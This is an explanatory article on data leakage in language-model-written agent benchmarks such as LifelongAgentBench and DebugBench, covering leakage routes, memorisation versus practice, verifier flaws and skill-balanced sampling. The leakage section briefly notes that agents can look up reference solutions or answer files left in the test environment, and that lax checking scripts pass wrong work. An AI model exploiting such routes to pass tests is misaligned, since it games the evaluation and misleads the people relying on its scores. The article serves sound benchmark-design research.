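# Preventing data leakage in agent benchmarks written by language models

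## What data leakage is and how it reaches an agent benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to compare language models, but a score is evidence of ability only if the tasks are new to the model. Data leakage, or contamination, occurs when test tasks, their answers or close equivalents appear in the model's training data or in places where the model can look them up during the test.

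In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and program code, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen collection, such as worked solutions to programming problems. The two collections together are its training data, and the training cutoff is the date after which developers added nothing to them. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), a study of leakage in 83 software engineering benchmarks, used StarCoder, a code model whose pretraining data anyone can inspect. That data comes from public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub from 2015 to 2022. Many other developers disclose neither the contents nor the sources of their pretraining data, so outsiders often cannot check whether it contains a given test.

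### The parts of an agent task

An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a shell, a database or a browser, to complete a task. A quiz needs only questions and answers, but an agent also needs somewhere to act. LifelongAgentBench, which Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, built to test whether agents learn from earlier tasks, contains a conveniently small example. The agent faces a database table of laboratory experiments. It has to mark experiment 105 as completed and set the hours spent on it to 48. One statement in SQL, the standard language for databases, is enough:

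`UPDATE experiment_data SET result_status = "completed", hours_spent = 48 WHERE experiment_id = 105;`

| Part | In the example | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request in plain English, with the names of the table and its columns | Yes |
| Environment | A MySQL database in a container (an isolated, disposable computer system), holding the table | Yes, through its tools |
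| Reference solution | The SQL statement above | No |
| Verifier | A program that computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the fingerprint of the correct result | No |

When a task asks for information instead of a change, the verifier compares the agent's submitted answer with the correct one. In both cases, the verifier ignores the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

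*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the same four components in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work. The reference solution shows that the task can be solved, and *SkillsBench* (2026) admits a task only if its reference solution passes the verifier every time. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma et al., 2026) defines a task as $T = (I, E, S, V, M)$, where $M$ is the configuration for running it and the other letters are the four parts in the table. The agent can access only $\mathcal{P}(T) = (I, E)$.

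That restriction applies only during the test run. A Terminal-Bench task is stored as a single folder containing the instruction, environment, solution and tests, so anyone who downloads the folder has all of them. How much a leaked verifier reveals depends on how it is written. A test script that lists the expected values is nearly as useful as the solution, while one that stores only a fingerprint of the correct table doesn't let anyone read the table from it.

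### Exact and semantic leakage

Zhou and colleagues define leakage formally. In a slightly shorter notation than theirs, let $C$ be the data from which developers build the model and $B$ the benchmark on which they evaluate it. Leakage occurs if either of two conditions holds. Exact leakage means that at least one test sample also appears in the training data:

$$B \cap C \neq \emptyset$$

Semantic leakage means that at least one test sample has an equivalent there:

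$$f(b, c) = 1 \quad \text{for some } b \in B \text{ and some } c \in C$$

The function $f$ returns 1 if the two samples are equivalent in meaning and 0 otherwise. If the request about experiment 105 appears word for word in the training data, the leakage is exact. If the training data instead contains a task to mark run 31 in a table called `lab_runs` as finished and set its hours to 20, most people would call the leakage semantic.

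The difficult part is $f$. In the LessLeak-Bench study, eight annotators in effect served as $f$, sorting pairs of samples under four labels: not related, related but not duplicates, semantically equivalent, and exact copies. Only the last two count as leakage. Exact copies may differ in formatting and comments, while semantically equivalent pairs may have renamed variables, small additions or deletions, or different code with the same function. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, but they judged only pairs that a program had already flagged for overlapping text, so they would not have seen a paraphrase in quite different words.

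*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) uses a wider definition, in which a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This includes more general problems with the same solution. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished items, while a function in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share very little text, so filters that search for shared strings miss such pairs. Seven standard methods combined removed 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates that the researchers had confirmed.

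How much leakage a study finds in a benchmark can depend heavily on how it defines leakage. Zhou and colleagues found 4 of MBPP's 974 problems in StarCoder's training data, while Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's. The models were trained on different data, which explains some of the gap, but a good part of it probably comes from what each team searched for and counted as a match.

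This problem is clearest in short tasks. On the wider definition, almost any tutorial on the `UPDATE` statement duplicates the task about experiment 105, since a reader of the tutorial could solve it, even though people ordinarily learn SQL this way. The shorter the solution, the more existing code counts as a duplicate of it. A task that needs a dozen shell commands in the right order is much less likely to have a duplicate, though each command appears in many scripts. No definition settles when a shared solution pattern becomes a leaked task, so researchers have to decide for themselves.

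### The routes by which a task leaks

Pretraining is the broadest route for leakage, and the most direct case is a copy of the benchmark itself in the training data. StarCoder's training data included a GitHub copy of QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one faulty line each, along with the fixes. A copy of an agent benchmark contains all four parts of every task. Research papers can also leak tasks. The appendix of LifelongAgentBench prints 26 of its tasks and gives the correct SQL for the database tasks, including experiment 105.

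Leakage often happens without any copying, because the benchmark and the training data draw on the same source. Zhou and colleagues traced several high leakage rates to this. BugsInPy collects faults from open-source Python projects, and six of those projects were also in StarCoder's data. This leaks the environment, which is the code where the agent has to find the fault. The repair may leak too if the training data includes a later version of the project. With benchmarks built from exercises on sites such as LeetCode, the training data contains both the problem and working answers, because users post their solutions on GitHub. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from GitHub and asks for a fix. Its overlap with training data is in the bug reports, which serve as the agent's instructions.

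SWE-bench also shows why a training cutoff gives limited protection: the material in a task can enter training data before anyone turns it into a task. The benchmark came out in October 2023, after the period that StarCoder's data covers, but the study still found duplicates of its samples in that data.

Removing the original questions from the training data does not stop this kind of leakage. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions and samples from other models may remain. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that new benchmarks spread quickly into forums and derivative datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another that has already been exposed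 to the test. Content that leaks in these ways is usually part of a solution, separated from its task, which makes it hard to recognise.

Fine-tuning has become a second important route for leakage in agents. Developers have language models write training tasks in bulk, often in the same format as the benchmark they will report. The prompt in *Meta-Task* (2026) specifies the same folder layout as Terminal-Bench. The one in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) even requires Terminal-Bench's canary string, a marker meant to let developers filter test files out of training data. Zou and colleagues generated 1,535 task environments, then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 2,852 of their recordings of a stronger model working in those environments. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by 14.2%.

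Fine-tuning mostly leaks the style of the instructions, the kind of environment and common solution patterns. It leaks a specific answer only if the generator, or the model that demonstrates the solutions, reproduces one it has seen. Zou and colleagues found that their tasks shared no run of 13 words with any Terminal-Bench instruction, and they found no reused task when they reviewed the most similar pairs more closely. However, they compared only the instructions, not the reference solutions or scoring criteria, so two differently worded tasks with the same solution would be hard to catch.

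An agent can look up the reference solution or the verifier's expected values during the test even if the model never saw them in training, so the training cutoff is irrelevant. An agent with a browser may find a published solution, and one with a shell may find an answer file that the benchmark's makers left in the environment. For this reason, *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent-generated business tasks, had reviewers check that the answers were stored only in a separate folder.

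### Memorising, practising and having the ability

A high score can come from memorisation, practice or ability, and discussions of leakage tend not to distinguish them. An agent that has memorised the task about experiment 105 produces the right statement because it has seen that text before, and may fail once the number and the columns change. An agent that has practised has worked through hundreds of small database tasks in the same format, but not this one. An agent with the ability can also change records correctly when both the database and the kind of request are unlike those in its training.

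To separate memorisation from generalisation, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the trained half but only to 48.8% on the other half, which indicates memorisation. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on the trained half and to 87.3% on the other half, so the model had learned something about MuSR puzzles in general. Its score on the related benchmark, a set of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves across the benchmark but not on related ones.

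However, the detective puzzles are a poor measure because random guessing scores about 24% and the model could hardly solve them before training. Practice also sometimes improves results on other tests. When the researchers trained on reworded MBPP problems instead of exact copies, accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. There is no sharp line between practice and ability, and only tests outside the practised format show how far a gain extends.

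In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish practice on a benchmark's type of task from leakage, and regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It still distorts comparisons between models. Across 56 models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones with the same pretraining compute by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The difference nearly vanished after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same relevant practice material. Memorised questions were probably not the cause, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had no advantage in the usual format but gained a large one when the researchers recast the questions as multiple choice.

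This effect can be large in agent benchmarks, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In LifelongAgentBench, some agents failed because they broke the required output format, and others because they never submitted a final answer. Practice fixes both problems without teaching any SQL, so if two agents know SQL equally well, the one used to the format will score higher.

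Some overlap between training and test tasks is legitimate, and a benchmark that measures learning requires it. Zhou and colleagues argue in the GDPevo paper that if the tasks are nearly identical, improvement may only reflect memorisation, while training on unrelated tasks may not help. They therefore spread a company's internal rules across the training tasks and test new combinations of them. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that shallow generalisation may be all users need if developers can train models on every common task. They accept this as a possible aim but want developers to state it openly, and they doubt that such coverage would equal the ability to handle something new.

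Benchmark makers can guard against leakage by rewriting existing tasks, having a language model generate new ones, or using only material newer than the model's training cutoff. They can also keep the test private, and model developers can filter it out of training data. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in an encoded form that a model can answer but not learn from. Whoever runs the test can also restrict what the agent can access while it works.

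## How a language model writes and checks new agent tasks

The most direct way to keep a task out of a model's training data is to write the task after training ends. People write tasks slowly, so some benchmark makers use a language model, called a generator, to write them. LifelongAgentBench, the source of the task about experiment 105, is a useful example because it uses only half of an earlier benchmark's method.

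### DebugBench: recent programs with inserted bugs

*DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models repair faulty programs. The model receives a short program with at least one bug and returns a corrected version. It has no tools, so it does not act as an agent. Earlier tests of this kind had 40 to 151 examples, and some had probably leaked. For example, ChatGPT could name every project in Defects4J, an older collection of Java bugs.

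Tian and colleagues took fresher material from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises where users publish their solutions. They collected 3,206 solutions that had passed all of LeetCode's tests for the exercise. All were from after June 2022, and their average date was April 2023. An earlier study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), supports filtering by date. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's results on programming problems from before and after their September 2021 training cutoff, and found that both models did worse on the later problems. On the earlier problems, the models did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub, but this association disappeared after the cutoff.

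GPT-4 then inserted the bugs. Each prompt contained a correct program and one of 15 bug types, such as an unclosed string or a wrong condition. GPT-4 had to rewrite the program with a bug of that type, explain it in 15 words, and add no comments that would reveal it. The researchers merged single-bug versions by rule to make programs with two, three or four bugs. GPT-4's work cost about $124, and the finished benchmark has 4,253 faulty programs in C++, Java and Python.

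Simple automatic checks required each altered program to fail at least one of LeetCode's tests, contain no revealing comments, and come with an explanation that matched the assigned bug type. Of 3,000 altered programs, 79.2% passed. Three experienced programmers then inspected 180 of the cases that had passed. In 92.1% of them, the bug was valid and resembled one that a programmer might really make, and the program contained no personal data. In one of the flawed cases, GPT-4 was supposed to call a method that did not exist, but instead made a function call itself endlessly. In another, it produced an undefined variable by naming it `undefined`, which few programmers would do by accident.

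DebugBench thus combined two defences, recent source material and synthetic alteration. Inserting a bug makes the question new, but the correct answer is still the original program. A model that has seen that program in training could restore it from memory, so protecting the answer depends on how recent the source material is.

The dates offer less protection than they seem to, because the filter applies to the solutions, not the exercises. A solution published in 2023 may be for an exercise that has been on the site for years and already has many similar solutions. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), which used DebugBench to compare other models, raises this concern. Those models all had training cutoffs before DebugBench appeared on GitHub, but their pretraining data may still have included the LeetCode problems and solutions.

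In one example from Tian and colleagues, GPT-4 had to repair a Java program that sorts one list of numbers to match the order of another. It replaced part of the program with simpler logic of its own and passed every test. A model that remembers a standard solution to an exercise could also pass by replacing code, without finding the bug.

Tian and colleagues also chose the date with only two of their six models in mind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they give the cutoff for these two as September 2021 in one place and July 2022 in another. One of the other four was DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which tracks scores by the month a problem was released, found that the base version of this model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September. Its results on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable. DeepSeek's training data therefore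 probably included LeetCode material from well into 2023, when many of DebugBench's solutions were already online. Leakage may partly explain why DeepSeek-Coder came closest of the open models to the commercial ones.

### Generating the database tasks

Zheng and colleagues cite DebugBench as their method for preventing data leakage, but for LifelongAgentBench they kept only one part of it, using a model to generate the data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the database tasks from scratch, so they had no human-written source material to filter by date.

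This removes the weakness of old exercises, but it also removes an independent source of correct answers. In DebugBench, a person had written the correct program and LeetCode's tests judged the repair, so GPT-4 supplied only the damage. In LifelongAgentBench, DeepSeek-R1 also supplies the answer. One of the simpler tasks, about a table of vehicles for sale, shows how the pipeline works:

1. **Choosing the skills.** A sampling procedure draws a few skills from a list of 22 and favours those that it has used least. For this task it drew three: selecting data, filtering by one condition, and sorting by one column.
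2. **Writing the query.** DeepSeek-R1 writes an SQL statement that uses these skills: `SELECT model, year, price FROM vehicle_inventory WHERE status = "available" ORDER BY price DESC;` The matching instruction, in plain English, is to list the model, year and price of every available vehicle, the most expensive first.
3. **Running the query.** The researchers execute the statement on a synthetic database, one filled with invented records.
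4. **Discarding bad tasks.** They throw out any task that turns out to be invalid or inconsistent. A query that names a missing column, for example, would produce an error here.
5. **Selecting the final set.** From 1,306 generated tasks they keep 500, in which every skill must appear at least 20 times.
6. **Inspecting a sample.** They read a random 10% of the tasks and look for errors in syntax and logic.

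The benchmark keeps 38% of the generated tasks. The researchers left out the rest either because DeepSeek-R1 got them wrong or to balance the skills, and they do not report how many they left out for each reason.

The instructions sometimes read like translations of the SQL. In a task about a shop's inventory, the agent has to find items in the same category as item 100, and the category is described in brackets as "determined dynamically via its category". This wording describes a subquery (a query inside another query), which is one of the skills the task has to contain. A real user would not give the agent this hint about the form of the solution.

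The manual inspection covers 50 of the 500 tasks. If 10 tasks were flawed, a random sample of 50 would miss all 10 about a third of the time. The inspection can therefore reveal a widespread fault in the generator, but it does little to find individual bad tasks. Zheng and colleagues' main account also gives no pass rate for the inspection, whereas Tian and colleagues give one for each of their criteria.

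### The operating-system tasks and their checking scripts

In the operating-system tasks, the agent works in a Linux system by writing commands in Bash. The skills are 29 Bash commands, such as `cp` for copying a file and `chmod` for changing who may read or edit it. DeepSeek-R1 again generates the tasks, but with fewer calls per task to save money. Zheng and colleagues sorted the tasks into simple, intermediate and complex, then kept 500 complex ones, which need 9 to 12 commands. The benchmark is meant to measure how well agents learn from examples of earlier successes, and in early tests such examples had helped little on the shorter tasks.

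A database task ends with either an answer or a changed table, and a program can compare both directly with the correct result. A Linux system has too many files and settings that may change harmlessly, so each task needs its own checking script. OpenJarvis' *lifelong_agent_env*, the documentation of an independent reimplementation, describes the procedure in three phases:

- A set-up command prepares a fresh container. In one task, it creates three user accounts.
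- The agent sends Bash commands and sees their output. In the same task, it has to put the three users into a new group, create a directory that only this group can open, and write a log file with the group's details.
- The checking script runs. An exit code of 0, the number by which a Linux program signals success, means that the agent passed. Any other number means that it failed.

Zheng and colleagues then destroy the container, since an agent with this much freedom can change things that are hard to undo.

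The quality of such a task depends mostly on its script. Another task requires the agent to copy a file into a backup directory, set the permissions of the copy to 644, and add the line "Backup completed" to a log. A checking script for these requirements could be as short as this:

`test "$(stat -c %a /backup/test.txt)" = 644 && grep -q "Backup completed" /logs/backup.log`

This illustrative script would accept a correct solution, but it would also accept an empty file with the right name and permissions, because it never compares the copy with the original. A stricter script might compare checksums, which are short values computed from the files' contents. Zheng and colleagues use checksums to verify changes to files. But a person or a model still has to think of every such condition for every task.

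### What running a task does not reveal

Running the reference query confirms that it works, but not that it answers the question in the instruction or that the question has only one answer. If DeepSeek-R1 writes a query that doesn't match its own instruction, the wrong result becomes the expected one, and an agent that answers correctly fails the task.

Zheng and colleagues print seven agent failures, and at least two of them look more like faults in the benchmark. In one, the agent has to list regions by their data usage and call length, and return five entries starting from the third. The instruction doesn't specify an order, and without one SQL does not define which entry is third. The agent guessed that it should sort by data usage. It then used `LIMIT 2, 5`, which in MySQL skips two rows and returns the next five, as the task requires. Zheng and colleagues call this syntax incorrect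 and blame the failure on it. The agent did make a mistake later, when it changed the clause to skip three rows, but even its first query could have failed because of the missing order.

The other case concerns insurance policies. The agent first returned too few rows, noticed this, corrected its query, and submitted the ten rows that the instruction describes. The benchmark marked the answer wrong. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the faulty first attempt, but under their own scoring rule only the submitted answer counts. It seems more likely that the reference answer was wrong, or that several policies had the same date, since a database may return those in any order.

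The checks also do not show that a task needs the skills it is labeled with. For example, several database tasks list column aliases (renaming a column in the query's output) as a skill. But query results in this benchmark contain no column names, so an agent can skip the renaming and still pass.

Faulty verifiers also occur in tasks that models didn't write. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks built from real reports of software problems. Language models reviewed the tests for 2,001 tasks and judged that 55% of the tasks had tests that could reject a correct solution. In about half of these cases, the tests covered behaviour that the report didn't specify. The models' verdicts will contain errors, but an experiment supports them. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the description, the agent solved the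 repaired tasks about two more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Wrong solutions also often passed the tests. Of 1,854 different solutions that passed in a cleaned version of the collection, at least 26% were wrong.

In the audit, 74% of the tasks that the agent never solved had tests that could reject a correct solution, compared with 20% of the tasks that it sometimes solved. A benchmark maker with time to read 50 tasks would therefore probably find more faults by starting with those that every agent fails than by choosing tasks at random.

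### The knowledge-graph tasks from GrailQA

The third group of tasks in LifelongAgentBench consists of 396 questions about a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and works and the relations between them. Zheng and colleagues took these questions from GrailQA, a public dataset from 2021, instead of having a model write them. They say that tasks generated entirely by language models often lack practical relevance. They do not elaborate, and the GrailQA questions in their appendix, such as whether a model of the Opel Super 6 is related to an Eagle Talon, are not obviously practical either.

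Each GrailQA question comes with a logical formula for finding the answer. Zheng and colleagues converted these formulas into sequences of two to nine actions that an agent can take. For example, to count the characters on the cover of *Tintin in the Land of the Soviets*, the agent lists the book's relations in the graph, follows the one that leads to the characters on its cover, and counts the results.

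The conversion changes the format of the solution, but the question and its answer have been public since 2021. The leakage defence therefore doesn't cover 396 of the benchmark's 1,396 tasks (28%). Every model that Zheng and colleagues tested came out in 2024 or later, so any of them could have had GrailQA in its training data. A memorised formula would help a model because it contains the relation to follow, and choosing that relation from a long list is a large part of the task.

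It is unknown whether this happened. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, completed only 28% of the knowledge-graph tasks when it saw no examples of earlier successes, so any leakage clearly did not make the tasks easy for it. The low score does not rule out leakage, though, because a model can remember a formula and still fail to turn it into the required actions. It is safest to report the results for the three environments separately, as Zheng and colleagues do, and not to treat the knowledge-graph score as a result on unseen tasks.

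### Whether a new task can already be familiar

The case for generated tasks rests on a simple argument: a model cannot have memorised a task that did not exist when its training ended. Let $c_m$ be the training cutoff of model $m$, and $w_t$ the date on which the generator wrote task $t$. Then

$$c_m < w_t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the training data of } m \text{ contains no copy made from } t$$

Most of the models tested in LifelongAgentBench cannot have learned from its generated tasks, because they are older than DeepSeek-R1, the model that generated them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the two main model families in the experiments, came out in 2024. This is a stronger guarantee than DebugBench could give, because it does not depend on what developers disclose about their training data. Two other tested models had learned from R1's outputs and may share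 its errors, but that is a different problem from task leakage.

The argument has a gap even when the tasks have just been written, because the date shows when the generator produced the text but not that the text is new. The generator is trained on the same web as the models being tested, and it may reproduce an exercise from its training data. This is unlikely for a long query over an invented table but quite possible for a one-line deletion. Only a comparison with existing material can rule it out. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix on building the tasks describes a contamination test, and Zheng and colleagues' project page does not mention one. The novelty of the tasks is therefore inferred from how the researchers made them, and nobody has measured it.

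A task with new details can also follow a familiar pattern. The database tasks concern hotel reviews, ticket sales, staff shifts and other common subjects of SQL courses. The invented insurance customers are called Alice Brown, Bob Green, Charlie White, Diana Black and Eve Gray. A generator tends to produce tasks that are typical of its training data, and other models have had the most practice with typical tasks. Many of the shorter tasks, like the one about experiment 105, would probably count as leaked under the wider definition of semantic leakage.

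Familiarity with a task's format can affect scores substantially even when no model has seen the tasks. Without any examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 74% of the database tasks and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 19%. After each had seen four earlier successes, Qwen completed 76% and Llama 73%. Four examples can hardly teach a model SQL, so Llama must have known most of it already. It probably lacked practice with this format or a similar one. A reader who saw only the scores without examples would conclude that Qwen was far better at databases, and using new tasks would not prevent that mistake.

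The argument also applies only to models whose training ended before the tasks were published, since later models could have trained on them. Anyone can download LifelongAgentBench from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. OpenJarvis' *lifelong_agent* loads it from there for use in another testing framework, so copies are already spreading. The download includes the correct sequences of actions as well as the questions, and OpenJarvis uses those sequences to imitate a knowledge graph when none is available.

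Published tests reach later models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, by giving them a few items from a benchmark and letting them continue the text. Some wrote out other items from the same benchmark, including the answer options and correct answers, or the full reference program. One output reproduced a typo from the original. In all, the researchers found leakage of 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. These benchmarks are old and widely copied, so the figures do not carry over to LifelongAgentBench, which is newer and less known. But LifelongAgentBench can leak in the same way, and although it was new in early 2025, a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on it.

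The makers of a generated benchmark, unlike those of a human-written one, can rerun their pipeline to get new tasks that test the same skills. This step, known as regeneration, restores the condition $c_m < w_t$ for every model that exists at that point. The makers also have to repeat the checks, including the inspection by hand, because the new tasks will contain new errors. Unless the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, a change in a model's score may reflect the tasks rather than the model.

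## Choosing the skills: balanced sampling and minimum coverage

New tasks can replace old ones only if they test the same abilities in similar proportions. A generator given no instructions about skills would probably write mostly queries that select and filter data, since those are the most typical. Zheng and colleagues control the mix by using a sampling program that favours little-used skills and by requiring at least 20 tasks per skill.

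### How balanced sampling works

Zheng and colleagues describe their sampling rule in words and give no formula, but a simple one with the same effect assigns each skill $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tasks that already use the skill. The probability of drawing a skill is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which describes a way to generate training tasks for agents, uses this formula to choose the apps that a task involves. With only three skills, the numbers could look like this:

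| Skill | Tasks so far | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested subquery | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Skipping rows with an offset | 4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Sorting by one column | 9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

If the program draws the nested subquery, that skill's count rises to 1 and its weight falls to 0.5. The probability of drawing it again next is then about 0.63. Over hundreds of draws, the counts move closer together.

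If each task contained only the skills drawn for it, the rule would hardly be needed. The ten database tasks that Zheng and colleagues print have four skills on average. Drawing four of the 22 skills at random for each of 500 tasks would put each skill in about 91 tasks, and rarely in fewer than 70.

But SQL skills depend on each other. A query that sorts or limits its results also has to select data, and a condition on a group's total usually requires grouping first. Seven of the ten printed tasks use `SELECT`, while `INSERT`, `DELETE` and `UPDATE` appear in one each. Even if the program never drew `SELECT`, most tasks would contain it. So although balanced sampling can make rare skills more common, it cannot make all 22 equally common.

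*Simulate to Generalize* combines the formula with a looser method. After the program chooses the apps, the prompt lists the ten least used functions of each app as priorities, but the generator may use others. This probably produces more natural tasks than a fixed list of required skills but gives less control over the final counts.

### Why the benchmark also needs a minimum

The sampling program can request each skill equally often, but the valid tasks may still be unbalanced because tasks for some skills fail the checks more often. Suppose it requests sorting in 60 tasks and nested subqueries in another 60. If 90% of the sorting tasks but only 30% of the subquery tasks are valid, 54 and 18 remain. A program that counts requests won't correct this imbalance, since both counts are 60. If it counts only valid tasks instead, it will request nested subqueries more often, which narrows the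 gap, but the final number still depends on chance and on when generation stops.

The benchmark therefore also needs a minimum-coverage threshold of 20 tasks per skill. Zheng and colleagues select the final 500 tasks by stratified sampling, dividing the generated tasks into groups and drawing from each group separately. This can meet the threshold only if the pool contains enough valid tasks for every skill. With 18 valid subquery tasks, no selection could reach 20, so the generator would have to write more.

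The threshold of 20 tasks per skill is fairly low. At four skills per task, 500 tasks contain about 2,000 uses of skills, so 20 is less than a quarter of what each skill would get if they were spread evenly. A set with nested subqueries in 20 tasks and `SELECT` in 400 would still pass.

Discarding tasks can also change the mix of tasks left for a skill. If DeepSeek-R1 makes more mistakes with complicated subqueries than with simple ones, the 20 tasks that remain may mostly use simple ones, which the count alone does not show.

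### What 20 tasks can show about a skill

The success rate on a small number of tasks is only a rough estimate of how an agent would do on many similar ones. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for 20 tasks and about 4 for all 500. So an agent that completes 10 of the 20 tasks for a skill could have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 tasks, nearly five times the minimum of 20.

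Comparing many skills at once makes false patterns likely. Suppose an agent is equally good at all 22 skills, with a true success rate of 50%, and is tested on 20 separate tasks per skill. By chance alone, its highest and lowest measured success rates would typically differ by about 40 percentage points. A chart of these results would seem to show strengths and weaknesses that don't exist.

Tasks in LifelongAgentBench overlap because each one usually tests several skills. One printed task is to find hotel guests who meet several conditions on their ratings and reviews, and it is labelled with eight skills, including grouping, sorting and multiple subqueries. A failure counts against all eight, even if the agent made only one mistake. Skills that usually occur together are particularly hard to separate. An agent that cannot group data will also do badly on conditions applied to groups, even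 if it knows how to write them.

Tasks with a single skill avoid this problem. The simplest printed example, which adds a payment to a table, lists only `INSERT`. But a benchmark with only such tasks would not test whether an agent can combine skills. A threshold of 20 ensures that a skill contributes to the overall score, but it is too low for a reliable score on that skill alone.

### Related and isolated tasks

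LifelongAgentBench measures whether agents learn from earlier tasks, so its tasks need to have skills in common. Zheng and colleagues measure how related two tasks are by the harmonic mean of two proportions. If $p_m$ is the share of task $m$'s skills that also occur in task $n$, and $p_n$ is the share of task $n$'s skills that also occur in task $m$, the relatedness is

$$r_{m,n} = \frac{2\,p_m\,p_n}{p_m + p_n}$$

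For example, if a task with four skills shares three of them with a task that has six, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.5, and the relatedness is 0.6. The formula simplifies to twice the number of shared skills divided by the total length of the two skill lists, here 6/10. Tasks with identical lists score 1. For tasks with no shared skills, the original formula divides zero by zero, but the simplified version gives 0.

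The task about vehicles for sale has three skills. Another printed task, which finds seats whose ticket prices vary by more than 50, has seven. Both involve selecting data and sorting by one column, so their relatedness is 4/10, or 0.4. Half of that score comes from `SELECT`, which most queries contain anyway. The formula gives common and rare skills the same weight, so it can overstate how related tasks are for learning.

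An isolated task is one whose skills appear in few or no other tasks, so earlier experience can't help with it. The minimum of 20 tasks per skill prevents the extreme case, but a skill can still be rare among the examples an agent sees, which in the experiments were its most recent successes. If a skill occurs in 20 of 500 tasks in random order, and the agent succeeds equally often with and without it, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of the last four successes used the skill. The chance rises to 48% with 16 examples and 93% with 64.

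This measure is not useful for detecting leakage. The task about experiment 105 and a task to change one customer's address would both list `UPDATE` and a single condition, so they would score 1, the same as an exact copy.

### Whether balanced skills affect leakage

Zheng and colleagues use balanced sampling to ensure coverage and the minimum to avoid isolated tasks. They address leakage separately, by having a model write the tasks.

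Balanced sampling could still help indirectly, by producing unusual combinations of skills. There are 7,315 ways to choose four skills from 22. Many of them are impossible in SQL, but the web is unlikely to have worked examples of all the rest. Favouring rare skills also shifts the benchmark away from the simplest queries, which probably have the most near-duplicates in training data.

However, the rule counts skills one at a time and ignores combinations. A benchmark could pair nested subqueries with sorting in all 20 of its subquery tasks and still meet the minimum. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) instead measures coverage by the variety of tool combinations that tasks require. Zheng and colleagues did not compare balanced and unbalanced tasks for overlap with training data, so any benefit against leakage is a guess. This would be simple to test by generating tasks with and without the sampling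 rule, then searching a public training collection for equivalents of both.

Balance could also make the test more predictable. The list of 22 skills is public, so a developer can generate practice tasks with a similar mix and train a model on every skill on the list. *Simulate to Generalize* already applies the 1/(1 + count) formula to training tasks, although for apps rather than SQL skills. A test with an unknown mix of skills is harder to prepare for in this way.

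A more certain drawback is that a balanced test differs from real use. Suppose an agent completes 90% of ordinary queries but only 40% of those with nested subqueries. If 95% of users' queries are ordinary and the rest have nested subqueries, the agent will complete 87.5% of all queries, but it will score 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Benchmark makers can correct for this by weighting the results according to real use, but they need to know how often people use each skill, and a score from 20 tasks is an unreliable basis for the calculation.

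### Building the skill list from real work

Balanced sampling can still leave out skills that aren't on the list. Zheng and colleagues' list of 22 skills distinguishes three kinds of subquery and three kinds of sorting but has no skill for joining two tables, one of the most common operations in real databases.

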